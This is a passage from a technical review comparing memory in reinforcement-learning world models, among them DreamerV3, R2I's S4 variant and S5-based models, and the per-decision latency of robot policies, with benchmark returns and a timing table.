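Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the next observation and reward, and then train on its predictions. DreamerV3, a widely used system of this kind, is built around a recurrent network. Its designers call this network a "recurrent state-space model", but it is nonlinear and not an SSM in the sense of S4 or Mamba.

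Samsami, Zholus and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models*, replaced DreamerV3's recurrent network with a modified S4 to make R2I. On the medium and hard versions of the POPGym repetition task, R2I outperformed DreamerV3 and all 13 of the benchmark's original designs. On a card-matching task, it roughly matched DreamerV3 at the easy level and did slightly better at the medium level. Samsami and colleagues conclude that R2I can remember across roughly 100 steps. That improves on DreamerV3 but falls far short of the 1,500 steps over which Ni and colleagues' Transformers remembered a clue, though the tasks differ in how much the agent has to store.

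*On Memory* (2025), a review of memory in world models, describes a comparison by Deng and colleagues in which an S4 design retained information longer and was more stable than recurrent and Transformer designs. The review also reports that a Transformer made better long predictions in the game Minecraft once it could retrieve stored memories by the player's position, so an explicit memory can help either design.

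A newer result supports that view. *Perception into Imagination* (2026) tests agents on a 13 × 13 Memory Maze. R2I reached an average return of 6.74 after 3 million steps. Giving it the processed visual input from the paper's new system did not help (6.08), but adding that system's explicit memory as well raised the return to 9.36. The new system reached 11.17 after 1 million steps, compared with 2.90 for DreamerV3, though its lead over R2I with both additions may be due to variation between training runs. R2I's recurrent state had evidently not kept everything useful about the maze. The experiment included no comparable Transformer, so it does not show whether attention would have kept more.

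World models can also use S5 to shorten training. *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models* (2025) rebuilds DreamerV3 around S5 because S5 processes recorded sequences in parallel and allows resets between episodes.

### Time per decision on real robots

A model with constant compute per step could help a robot choose its next action before the current one ends, but in practice attention over past steps is seldom the cause of the delay. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot made ten decisions a second. Camera data took about 30 ms to arrive, processing took 5 ms, and the policy, a small image network without attention, took another 5 ms on a desktop accelerator. Even an infinitely fast policy would have cut the total delay of 40 ms by only an eighth. But raising the policy's delay to 60 ms made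 the robot's movements jerky and sharply reduced its performance.

Larger policies take up more of the time. *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) compares four on the same accelerator with the same software settings:

| Policy | Time per prediction |
|---|---|
| Geometric Action Model | 17.5 ms |
| π0.5 | 29.2 ms |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 70.1 ms |
| Cosmos Policy | 382.4 ms |

Cosmos Policy uses diffusion, which refines an action over several passes, while the fastest model predicts it in one. Better software then reduced the fastest time to 6.9 ms. Speed thus depends heavily on the number of passes and the software, and replacing attention with recurrence would change neither. On a real robot, *JEPA Policy* (2026) measured a median delay of 20.1 ms from camera frame to a planned series of actions, within the 100 ms action period. One prediction in twenty took more than 63.3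 ms.

These timings include no SSM and don't test policies that read a long history, where recurrence could save time. If a robot stored 196 tokens for each camera frame at ten frames a second, then after about six seconds comparing tokens would account for most of the arithmetic in a Transformer with vectors of 2,048 numbers. A recurrent policy would take the same time per decision after an hour as after a minute, but its state would have to retain the earlier details the task requires, such as where the robot left a tool.
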